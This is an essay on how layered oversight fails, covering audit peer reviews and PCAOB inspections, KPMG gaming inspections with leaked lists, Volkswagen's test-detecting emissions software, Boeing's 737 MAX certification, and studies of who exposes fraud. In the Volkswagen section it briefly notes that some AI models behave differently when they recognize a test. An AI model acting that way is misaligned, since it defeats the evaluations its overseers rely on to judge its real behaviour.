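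Engineers use the term *design diversity* for backups that do the same job in a different way. The guidance system of the European rocket Ariane 5 lacked it on its first flight in 1996. The guidance computer and its identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other because both had to process a number too large for their software. According to Downer, experiments suggest that different designs fail together less often than identical ones, but more often than they would if their failures were independent.

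Different designs don't help if they all depend on the same thing. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean, and engines of four different makes would have taken in the same ash. Some systems therefore use different inputs, such as air pressure, radar and satellite signals for measuring an aircraft's altitude. Parts can also fail together because the same people worked on them. All three engines of one Lockheed airliner leaked oil because the same mechanics had left the seals off. Airlines that fly twin-engined planes across wide oceans must now use different people for each engine when both need the same job.

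Even then, designers tend to share an idea of what is normal. In Downer's example, a 20-pound swan will damage any engine built to survive 4-pound birds, whoever designed it. Likewise, Ann's two kinds of count will both miss a supplier who bills her for steaks he never delivered. Making the layers different reduces the faults they all miss, but only among the kinds of fault somebody has thought of.

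A chain of checkers can also become less diverse through its own reviews. If Carol counts steaks and reports skimming, Dan may recount the till, find it correct and mark her report as a false alarm. After a few such reviews, she will stop mentioning steaks. A majority vote has the same defect when two checkers who share a blind spot outvote the one who can see the fault.

Someone or something has to decide what to do when checks disagree, and it is hard to provide a backup for that decision-maker. Downer notes that if engineers duplicated the device that chooses between two systems, they would need another device to choose between the duplicates. One solution is to respond to any disagreement in the same way, without deciding which check is right. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two separately written programs controlled the signals around Gothenburg, and the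 signals turned red if the programs gave different results. This rule occasionally stops a train unnecessarily. Ann could adopt the same rule and send someone to investigate whenever the till and the steaks disagree, regardless of Dan's opinion of the till.

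## What happened when US auditors got an inspector of their own?

Companies that sell shares to the American public must hire an outside firm to audit their accounts. Since the 1970s, the United States has added several layers of oversight of these firms, and the firms have had years to adapt to each one.

### The review that Andersen passed

Until 2002, the large audit firms reviewed one another every three years. Each firm had another firm examine some of its audits and its system of *quality control*, meaning the rules, training and internal reviews meant to keep its audits sound.

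Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an energy trader that filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its earnings. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review*, Deloitte & Touche conducted Andersen's last *peer review*, examining 240 of Andersen's audits and making additional checks because of Enron. The Public Oversight Board, an industry watchdog, sent three or four of its own auditors to monitor Deloitte. Andersen, Deloitte and the board thus formed three layers of oversight above Enron's own accountants. Deloitte gave Andersen an unqualified pass.

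Deloitte did find some faults, which Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) lists: poor documentation on some audits, poor communication with clients' *audit committees* (the directors who oversee a company's accounts), and shortcomings in the letters in which managers vouch for what they have told the auditor. None of this changed the overall verdict, and that seems to have been normal. CNN (2002) reported that staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, had gone through the peer reviews of the five biggest firms. They often found what they considered major mistakes, which the reviewers had ignored in their final assessments.

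Deloitte had reason to go easy on Andersen, even though the two competed for clients. Every large firm had to undergo a review by another, and all of them had reason to avoid a scandal that would bring in the government. The verdict was also narrower than it sounded. Deloitte found "reasonable assurance" that Andersen's quality control met professional standards, but a firm can have good rules and 240 decent audits and still fail badly with one large client.

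In the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Report Reveals “Systemic and Catastrophic Failure” of Financial Oversight in Enron Case*, Senator Joe Lieberman complained that virtually nobody in a "multi-layered" system of watchdogs had seen the disaster coming. Andersen itself collapsed in 2002, after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, too late to save the firm. (Economists have since used Andersen's collapse to estimate how much corporate fraud stays hidden.)

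### A new layer

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation that writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can fine them. Unlike Deloitte, it does no audits that the firms it inspects could review in turn. The SEC appoints its board members and approves its budget and standards. SEC commissioner Peirce (2024) calls this role an "external quality control function" that Congress gave the SEC.

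Every year the PCAOB inspects each firm that audits at least 100 public companies. It inspects smaller firms at least every three years, and it must publish a report on each inspection. In 2025 its inspectors visited more than 200 firms and looked at parts of more than 880 audits, according to board member George Botic's speech *Confidence in the Capital Markets*. Inspectors choose most of the audits because they look risky and some at random.

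The most widely used measure is the share of inspected audits with a *Part I.A deficiency*, which means that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The name comes from a section of the inspection report. The accounting researcher Aobdia points out that inspectors can fault an audit for poor work even if the client's accounts are correct. In the restaurant, this would be like finding that Bob had not counted the till on a night when no money was missing.

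### KPMG and the stolen lists

In September 2014 the PCAOB reported deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it had inspected, or 46 per cent, up from 34 per cent a year earlier. The SEC's accounting staff were highly critical, and KPMG made better inspection results a priority. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), a settlement order in which KPMG admitted the facts, describes how the firm got them.

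KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected it. Before leaving the PCAOB in 2015, Sweet copied its confidential list of the KPMG audits it planned to inspect that year, along with its criteria for choosing them. Sweet testified that at lunch on his first day at KPMG, David Middendorf, a senior partner in the office responsible for the firm's quality control, asked him whether a certain bank was due for inspection. The next day, according to Sweet, Middendorf told him to remember where his paycheck came from.

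KPMG got the 2015 list too late to alter the files, because it had already locked nearly all of them. But Sweet could tell some of the partners in charge why the PCAOB had picked their audits, which helped them prepare their answers. In its training materials, KPMG stressed the importance of giving inspectors the "best first answer". KPMG had also hired a consultant to predict which audits the PCAOB would choose in 2016, and Sweet passed on what he knew about the selection process.

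The 2016 list arrived in time for KPMG to act on it. Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspector angry about missing a promotion, phoned Cynthia Holder, a former colleague who had followed Sweet to KPMG, and read her the names of 13 clients. KPMG had already issued its audit reports on them, but auditing standards allowed it 45 days to assemble the final files. Sweet, Holder and others used this time to go over seven bank audits and suggest changes to the *workpapers*, the record of the auditors' work and conclusions. To hide the reason, a partner told the audit teams that this was a routine review of 35 banks.

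It worked very well. Inspectors had often criticized how KPMG checked banks' allowances for bad loans, but in 2016 they had no comments on this work. They marked two of the audits Sweet had reviewed as successes whose causes the PCAOB wanted to understand. One of the partners, Thomas Whittle, worried that if KPMG couldn't get the next list, the deficiencies would return and be hard to explain.

Once the scheme came out, the PCAOB inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks to replace the ones the firm had known about, and found deficiencies in the bad-loan work at six of them. The comparison isn't perfect, since these were different banks and the inspectors had good reason to look harder. Still, it is an unusually clear case of a measure improving without the thing it measures. Investors had received their audit reports before anybody changed the workpapers, so the changes couldn't help them.

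In early 2017 Wada supplied a list of 47 clients whose audits were still under way. Middendorf called it "too good not to use." This time KPMG could have done more auditing as well as improving the files, though only for clients on the list. But Sweet warned one partner about a coming inspection, and the partner suspected that the firm had confidential information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which told the PCAOB. The inspectors had not noticed anything wrong, so the discovery depended on the partner's suspicion and on her colleagues passing it on.

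KPMG's auditors also cheated on its training exams. People at every level shared answers, and some partners asked their subordinates for them. Until late 2015 the pass mark was part of the exam's web link, so anyone who changed the "70" could pass with a lower score. Twenty-eight auditors did this at least four times, and some passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers right. Some of the shared answers were for exams in training that the SEC had ordered in 2017 as a sanction for a bad audit. Nobody reported the sharing to the firm's ethics hotline before KPMG began to investigate.

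KPMG paid a $50 million penalty and now locks its electronic workpapers within two business days of issuing a report, which leaves little time for this kind of revision. A jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud in 2019, and several others pleaded guilty. In a separate case in 2022, a federal appeals court ruled that a regulator's confidential plans were not "property" under the fraud laws, and the convictions of Middendorf and Wada were overturned as a result. The SEC's order against KPMG still stands, but it is now harder to prosecute the leak of an inspection list as fraud.

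### Do inspections improve audits?

KPMG's case shows how far a firm may go to pass an inspection, but most firms may respond to inspections by auditing better. It is hard to test whether they do with American data alone, because the PCAOB inspects every firm that audits US public companies, and its inspections began alongside many other reforms.

Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect these auditors, but some governments wouldn't let its inspectors in. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in a client's *internal controls*, its safeguards against error and theft. Lamoreaux found a benefit both in countries with their own audit regulator and in countries without one. However,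 a government that keeps foreign inspectors out probably differs in other ways that affect audits.

DeFond and Lennox avoid that problem by comparing American firms according to what the inspectors had told them. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017), they control for lasting differences between firms and for events that affect every firm in a given year. When inspectors criticized more of a firm's work on internal controls, the firm later gave more clients a failing verdict on their controls. In a 2015 version of the paper, DeFond and Lennox report that the additional failing verdicts went to clients that deserved them, which suggests that firms weren't simply trying to look strict. Audit fees also rose.

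Inspections appear to improve even audits that no inspector will see. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality...?*, studied companies in 55 countries that did not sell shares in the United States but whose auditors were registered with the PCAOB. The PCAOB does not inspect those companies' audits, but the audits improved after its first inspection of the auditor, beyond any effect of the threat of inspection. This is the best evidence that inspections can do more than teach firms to prepare for them, since the firms had no reason to prepare these files for an inspector.

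Audit firms also inspect themselves, with less encouraging results. According to *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, audit teams can often predict which of their audits the firm will select, and they put extra effort into those. This somewhat improves the clients' financial reporting that year. After a favourable rating, the team returns to its previous level of effort. After an unfavourable one, it works harder on the client's later audits, but this improves the client's reporting only in firms whose internal inspections satisfy the PCAOB.

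So a bad inspection result seems to have a more lasting effect than a good one, and the quality of the inspection matters. If an audit partner can guess which file will be inspected, she will spend her time on it, just as Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher concentrates on what will be tested.

### Eight per cent

In 2020 the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 12 per cent of the audits it inspected at the Big Four: Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY), KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). These firms audit about 80 per cent of the American stock market by value. *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (Ho, 2025) gives their combined rate as 16 per cent in 2021, 26 per cent in both 2022 and 2023, and 20 per cent in 2024. The rate for 2025, which the PCAOB published in August 2026, was 8 per cent.

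The table shows each firm's rates, in per cent, as reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). BDO and Grant Thornton are smaller firms that also have yearly inspections.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21 | 14 | 5 |
| EY | 37 | 28 | 5 |
| KPMG | 26 | 20 | 13 |
| PwC | 18 | 16 | 9 |
| Big Four together | 26 | 20 | 8 |
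| BDO | 86 | 60 | 34 |
| Grant Thornton | 54 | 48 | 33 |

A published rate like this depends on both the auditors and the inspectors. Suppose 25 of every 100 inspected audits have a serious flaw and the inspectors find and publish four fifths of the flaws. The published rate is then 20 per cent. It falls to 8 per cent if only ten audits are flawed and the inspectors are as strict as before. It also falls to 8 per cent if 25 audits are still flawed but the inspectors find and publish only about a third of the flaws. And if firms take special care with the audits they expect the PCAOB to choose, the number with a flaw may fall to ten in 100 among inspected audits but stay at 25 in 100 among the rest.

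The firms naturally favour the explanation that audits got better. EY told Ho and Flook that its result, its best ever, came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Deloitte credited "human-led, AI-powered" auditing, among other things. The Center for Audit Quality, the profession's trade group, also sees real progress. Its *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) notes that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six firms in 2025 led to a *restatement*, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. This is only partly reassuring, because restatements were also rare in recent years, when deficiency rates were much higher, and a company can only correct an error that somebody has found.

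The Center adds that inspection results may not be representative of a firm's audits or comparable from year to year, because the PCAOB chooses audits by risk. This is a fair warning, and it applies to good results too. If the rates can't be compared across years, the improvement to 8 per cent isn't evidence of progress.

### Better audits or softer inspectors?

George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that better auditing can explain the whole fall. His article on Columbia Law School's blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), begins with how the PCAOB's situation had changed. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, though the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, reduced its budget and required it to cut staff. One large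 law firm told audit firms that there had "never been a better time" to challenge inspection findings.

A firm has 30 days to object to a draft of its inspection report, and the board can then change the findings. After the board approves the final report, the firm can also ask the SEC to review it before the public sees it. All of this is confidential, so Kramer looks for indirect evidence. In 2025 the reports on all four firms had the same date. In 2026 the reports on Deloitte and KPMG were dated 21 May, the one on PwC 12 June and the one on EY 22 July. Kramer thinks the most plausible explanation for the gap is that some firms persuaded the board or the SEC to intervene. He thinks the board is more likely, because an SEC review would normally leave a redacted version of the report on the PCAOB's website, and he found none.

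He also points out that the PCAOB's new chairman, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY, the firm whose rate fell furthest. PCAOB rules may have required the chairman and his chief of staff to stay out of any challenge by EY, but nobody has said whether they did.

Kramer calculates that the fall in the Big Four's rate had about a one in 14,000 chance of happening by luck. Rates were already falling, which made luck an unlikely explanation from the start, so a better test is how far the results beat the existing trend. If each firm had improved by as many percentage points in 2025 as it did in 2024, inspectors would have found about 35 deficient audits at the four firms. They reported 20. EY accounts for about nine of the 15 fewer deficient audits and PwC for three. Those two firms' reports came late. Deloitte and KPMG were close to their trends.

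That pattern fits Kramer's suspicion, but a two-year trend is a weak basis for accusing anyone, and EY's large investment could produce the same result. Kramer admits that he is piling one speculation on another, but he finds it more speculative that all four firms made massive improvements at once.

Kramer gives too little weight to two facts. First, the fall began before the new board arrived. In September 2025 Botic, then the acting chairman and previously the head of inspections, said the staff were far enough along to be certain that the rates were coming down again. He couldn't yet say by how much, so his statement supports a fall but not necessarily one to 8 per cent. Second, the rate was 12 per cent in 2020, when Deloitte's was 4 per cent. Kramer measures the trend from 2022, which was a peak, and this makes 8 per cent look more astonishing than it does beside the 2020 rate.

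The earlier figures don't rule out a change in how strict the inspectors were, however. The Big Four's rate more than doubled between 2020 and 2022. Audits may really have become that much worse in two years, perhaps because of the pandemic. But if stricter inspection caused part of the rise, more lenient inspection could have caused part of the later fall, even without any interference from above.

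The smaller firms' results are ambiguous. BDO and Grant Thornton improved too, which suggests a change across the profession, but their combined rate fell by a little over a third in 2025, while the Big Four's fell by three fifths. The Big Four's larger drop could have happened because the regulator became kinder to the most powerful firms, or because those firms spent the most on their audits. The penalties are just as ambiguous. JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's fines in auditing cases halved in 2025 to $17.6 million, which was still above the average for the previous five years.

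Better preparation has attracted less attention than either of the other explanations, probably because it involves no scandal. A firm can guess without a stolen list that the PCAOB will look at an audit involving a troubled bank or a complicated merger. It can legally put its best people on that audit, have a specialist review the file and rehearse the first meeting with the inspectors. This preparation can improve the audit itself, though some of it only improves the file. After twenty years of inspections, the firms presumably know a lot about what inspectors like to see.

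My best guess is that real improvement explains much of the fall since 2023, but that something else explains a good part of the sudden drop in 2025.

### How to find out

Kramer's suspicion is the easiest to check, because the draft reports exist. Comparing them with the published ones would show which findings, if any, the board or the SEC removed. Companies' audit committees can ask their auditors for the drafts, because PCAOB rules allow a firm to share them with its clients. Kramer thinks Congress could demand them too. A deletion wouldn't prove favouritism, since the staff may have been wrong, but people could then debate the reasons for it.

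The drafts would not show whether the inspectors had become more lenient. To find out, the PCAOB could take inspected audits from 2023 and 2025, hide the dates and earlier verdicts, and have one group of inspectors grade them all again. If the 2025 audits were no better than the 2023 ones, the inspectors' standard must have dropped. Auditors have to keep their workpapers for seven years, so the files should still exist. The dates might be hard to hide in files full of dated transactions, but the earlier verdicts could still be withheld from the graders.

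The same graders could examine audits from both years that the PCAOB never selected. Preparation could not be the main cause if those audits had improved as much as the inspected ones, but it probably would be if only the inspected audits had improved. The two groups would need to be similar in risk, because the PCAOB deliberately picks harder audits. KPMG's ten replacement banks were an accidental test of this kind.

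Restatements over the next few years will also provide some evidence, but they are slow to appear, few in number, and partly dependent on how hard auditors and regulators look for errors. The PCAOB could at least publish its own explanation of the much better 2025 results. It issued a staff study of why the large firms had improved when it released the 2024 results, but it released the 2025 results without one.

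### Checking the firms' own checks

The PCAOB is meanwhile changing what it inspects. Its *Draft 2026-2030 Strategic Plan Goals and Objectives* (2026) would make each firm's system of quality control the main object of inspection, with reviews of individual audits as a supplement. Demetrios Logothetis, its chairman since early 2026, spent 40 years at EY and so knows what inspections are like for the firms being inspected, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB chairman Logothetis plans overhaul of audit inspections to protect investors* (2026). According to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026), he wants inspectors to use the firms' internal assessments to identify risky clients, and said this could lead the PCAOB to inspect more audits.

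There is a good case for this, because a flaw in a firm's training or staffing can spoil hundreds of audits, and an inspector who finds it does more good than one who finds a single bad file. But Deloitte's review of Andersen also looked at a system of quality control, and found it satisfactory. At KPMG, the people responsible for quality control received the stolen lists, so an inspector who relied on their assessments would have been trusting people who were cheating.

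Botic supports more attention to quality control, but he has warned that the PCAOB should hesitate to move away from its present method of choosing and reviewing individual audits before considering whether that method has been "the biggest driver" of better audits. The study by DeFond and Lennox gives his warning some support, since the firms in it responded to criticism of particular audits.

The overhaul is based on the QC 1000 standard, which the PCAOB adopted in 2024 under its previous leadership. It requires firms to evaluate their quality control every year and report the result to the PCAOB. For firms that audit more than 100 public companies, it originally added another layer, an *external quality control function*, in which at least one person from outside the firm would have examined the main judgements behind that evaluation. Thomson Reuters' *Divided SEC approves PCAOB’s quality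 control standard* reports that auditors and the US Chamber of Commerce objected strongly, partly because the PCAOB had not asked for comments on this requirement before adopting it.

In June 2026 the new board proposed dropping the outside reviewer, and the Center for Audit Quality (2026) supported the change. The board adopted the amendments to QC 1000 in September, saying they would reduce costs without compromising investor protection. The SEC approved them on 2 November, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*, and the standard takes effect on 15 December without the outside reviewer.

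It is hard to say how much investors have lost. The reviewer would have assessed the firm's evaluation of its own system for checking its audits, which is several steps removed from any company's accounts. The firm would also have chosen and paid the reviewer, who might have hesitated to upset it in the hope of more work. But an outsider might have asked why KPMG's worst area had suddenly become one of its best. The PCAOB can still ask such questions itself, but if it relies more on the firms' own evaluations, it will need other ways of finding out when they are wrong.

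## Who finds the faults that pass every official check?

Somebody outside the official chain may still notice a fault that passes every check in it. Regulators fully approved Volkswagen's diesel cars and Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, and understood the serious faults in both only later. A small university team exposed the fault in the cars, but nobody exposed the airliner's fault before two of the aircraft crashed.

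### Cars that recognized the test

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the United States, it must show that the car's exhaust meets federal limits. It runs the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds, and sends the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA can repeat the test in its own laboratory before it approves the model. California sets its own limits and approves models separately. Volkswagen's diesels passed all these checks for model years 2009 to 2015.

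Volkswagen cars passed official emissions tests because their software, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, detected when a car was being tested and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. A car on rollers is easy to recognize because its wheels turn while its steering wheel stays still. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Yacobucci (2015), of the Congressional Research Service, reported that Volkswagen had admitted installing the software in nearly half a million vehicles.

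The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, asked West Virginia University to test European diesels on American roads. The ICCT wasn't looking for cheats. Its officials expected American diesels to be cleaner than those sold elsewhere because they had to meet stricter limits, according to Reuters' *VW's clean diesel strategy unraveled by outside emissions tests*. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) did the work for about $69,000, after proposing a budget of about $194,000.

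*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports on-road exhaust measurements from three cars fitted with portable instruments. According to the ICCT's summary, *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*, the team drove set routes in California and took one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the cars were also tested in California's own laboratory.

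One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road, and the other emitted 5 to 20 times the permitted amount, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit, so neither the instruments nor California's hills could easily explain the difference.

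A gap between laboratory and road results does not prove cheating, and the university lacked the regulators' power to demand an explanation. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them, but California tested the repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015, after the regulators threatened to withhold approval of its diesels for the next year. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers, says that "serendipity played a major role" and that California's regulator "carried the torch".

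### Why another laboratory would not have helped

Suppose the limit is 1 unit of pollution, and a car emits 0.8 in the laboratory and 20 on the road. The carmaker, the EPA and a third laboratory would all measure 0.8, and an auditor who reviewed all three tests would find that they agreed. Averaging a hundred such tests would give a very precise estimate of the car's emissions in the laboratory, but no information about its emissions on the road.

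Every laboratory's test missed the same thing, just as every count of Ann's till misses skimming. Paying the testers more would not have exposed Volkswagen's software, and neither would planting a car with a broken exhaust filter among the ones they tested. The software also went further than the skimming waiters, because it detected the test and cut emissions in response. Some AI models also behave differently when they recognize a test. A regulator can respond by making the test harder to recognize. A week after it accused Volkswagen, the EPA told carmakers that it was adding evaluations designed to look for such software, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015).

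Laboratory tests were misleading for other makes as well. The ICCT (2017) summarizes a study of 11 major vehicle markets, in which diesel cars and vans that had passed in the laboratory emitted on average 2.3 times the nitrogen oxide limit in real driving. Not every maker necessarily had illegal software, since an engine tuned for the speeds and temperatures of the official test may do worse at others.

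The most shocking gap between a measure and the truth doesn't always do the most harm. The same study estimates that excess diesel emissions caused 1,100 deaths in the United States in 2015, and that heavy vehicles such as trucks and buses had ten times the impact of cars. So all the country's diesel cars, including Volkswagen's, accounted for roughly 100 of those deaths.

### What the FAA did not know

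The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves American aircraft designs, doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it delegates much of the checking to *authorized representatives*. They act for the FAA but work for the manufacturer whose aircraft they check.

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions, and it relied on a single sensor to detect them. Faulty readings from that sensor activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

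The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on an 18-month investigation and about 600,000 pages of records. It describes several things that people at Boeing knew and the FAA apparently did not:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, but the investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
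- In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. An authorized representative agreed to the plan.
- In 2016 an authorized representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and about whether pilots could cope if MCAS kept activating. The representative did not pass these concerns to the FAA.
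- In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. Within hours, it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

Unlike the testers who measured Volkswagen's exhaust, some of these monitors had seen the fault, or at least strong signs of it, but the information went no further. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39 per cent of the authorized representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

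But the committee's staff say that the FAA also didn't question Boeing closely enough about training and design, and that its offices didn't share what they knew about MCAS. In other cases, FAA managers overruled their technical experts and sided with Boeing.

The government's own auditor agrees with the main point of the House report, which a reader might suspect of exaggeration because Democratic staff wrote it and its tone is angry. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's calmer report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), concludes that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. An extra layer that checked only whether everyone had followed the process would therefore have approved the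 aircraft too.

On the day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS pushed down the nose of the same aircraft. A third pilot, travelling in the spare cockpit seat, recognized the problem and told the crew which switches would cut the system's power. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches, so the next crew lacked information that might have saved them.

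The FAA grounded the aircraft after the second crash, and Boeing changed the software. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the simulator tests the FAA used, as part of testing the repair, to see how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The investigators worked for a Republican chairman and relied heavily on whistleblowers.

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The act also gives the FAA a say in choosing representatives and penalizes managers who interfere with their work. Two months later, the Office of Inspector General still thought it unclear whether the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing.

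In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years. It also let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for individual aircraft, which the FAA had taken over after the crashes. So in 2026 Boeing employees still check Boeing's aircraft for the FAA, under stricter rules about what they must report.

### Who exposes corporate fraud?

Two famous scandals are too few to show how often outsiders succeed where official monitors fail. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first revealed the fraud.

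In 64 cases, the company's own managers or directors revealed the fraud. The table shows who exposed the other 152. The last column gives more weight to frauds that led to larger settlements and fines.

| Who exposed the fraud | Per cent of cases | Per cent, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17 | 17 |
| Short sellers (investors who bet that a share price will fall) | 14 | 14 |
| Financial analysts | 14 | 16 |
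| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13 | 9 |
| The press | 13 | 23 |
| Auditors | 11 | 7 |
| The SEC | 7 | 6 |
| Customers, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 11 | 8 |

The auditors and the SEC, whose job is to protect investors from false accounts, together exposed 26 frauds, the same number as employees. The industry regulators were mostly bodies with other duties, such as checking medicines or energy markets, which came across the fraud during their normal work.

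These figures do not mean that an employee is a better fraud detector than an auditor, since a large company has thousands of employees and only one audit firm. As Dyck and colleagues point out, the count also leaves out every fraud that an auditor or a director stopped before the public heard of it. Deciding who exposed a fraud first is sometimes a matter of judgement. They credit the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower. Some of the journalists may have had secret tips from employees, in which case the table understates the role of insiders.

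Many people who knew about a fraud had good reason to keep quiet. Among the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said the company had fired them, pushed them out or changed their duties significantly. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15 per cent of those whose client's fraud came out in some other way.

Rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. American law lets people who report fraud against the government keep 15 to 30 per cent of the money it recovers. These rewards matter most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of healthcare frauds and 14 per cent of frauds in other industries. There were only 17 healthcare cases, but the difference is hard to attribute to chance, and Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the rewards had encouraged baseless lawsuits.

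Official monitors respond to incentives too. Auditors exposed 6 per cent of the frauds that ended before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and 24 per cent of those that ended after it. The second figure comes from just nine cases. Still, auditors had much the same access to the books in both periods, so many earlier auditors could probably have found more.

### Estimating the frauds that nobody found

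*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal to estimate how many corporate frauds stay hidden. All of Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who did not want to inherit old mistakes, and journalists and short sellers were looking for the next Enron. The former clients therefore came under unusually close scrutiny, which they could not have foreseen when deciding whether to cheat.

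The method rests on two assumptions. Before the collapse, Andersen's clients committed fraud as often as other companies did. Afterwards, the extra scrutiny exposed all the fraud among them. If both are true, then

share of fraud normally detected = (rate of exposed fraud at other companies) ÷ (rate of exposed fraud at Andersen's former clients)

Dyck and colleagues counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Their results imply that auditors detected about 7 cases of fraud among 353 former Andersen clients (2 per cent) and 14 among 2,404 other companies (0.6 per cent). Dividing the second rate by the first gives 29 per cent. The same calculation for serious corrections to published accounts, which were much more common, gives 34 per cent. Combining the two, they conclude that only about a third of fraud comes to light in normal times,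 with a margin of error from 24 to 45 per cent.

They also estimate the rate of securities fraud, a broader category that includes hiding important facts from investors. In an average year, about 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing securities fraud that somebody later exposed. If the exposed cases are a third of the total, about 10 per cent of large companies were committing it.

The estimate depends heavily on the first assumption. If Andersen's clients had cheated twice as often as other companies, the true detection rate would be two thirds instead of one third. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. Some of those measures count only frauds that somebody caught, so a lenient auditor could have made its clients look cleaner than they were. But others are based on suspicious patterns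 in the accounts themselves, and those showed no sign that Andersen's clients were worse either. From 2004 to 2006, once the special scrutiny had faded, the two groups had similar rates of exposed misconduct.

The second assumption is certainly false, since no scrutiny finds everything, and this error lowers the estimate of hidden fraud. If the extra scrutiny exposed only 80 per cent of the fraud at Andersen's former clients, the normal detection rate would be about 26 per cent.

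Two other problems could make the estimate too high. All the securities fraud cases are allegations that the companies settled out of court. Also, after Enron, lawyers may have been quicker to sue a former Andersen client, and a new auditor may have been quicker to blame Andersen for a debatable figure. This suspicion would add false alarms only among former Andersen clients.

The estimate also rests on few cases. Two fewer auditor-detected frauds among the former Andersen clients would have raised the detection rate from 29 to 41 per cent. When Dyck and colleagues applied their method directly to securities fraud in general, the detection rate was 47 per cent, which would mean that about 7 per cent of large companies were cheating. They prefer the lower rate because the extra scrutiny was mostly about accounting and probably missed other kinds of deception. That choice is reasonable, but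 the well-known figure of 10 per cent depends on it. I trust the finding that a lot of fraud stays hidden more than any particular number.

### What the finders had

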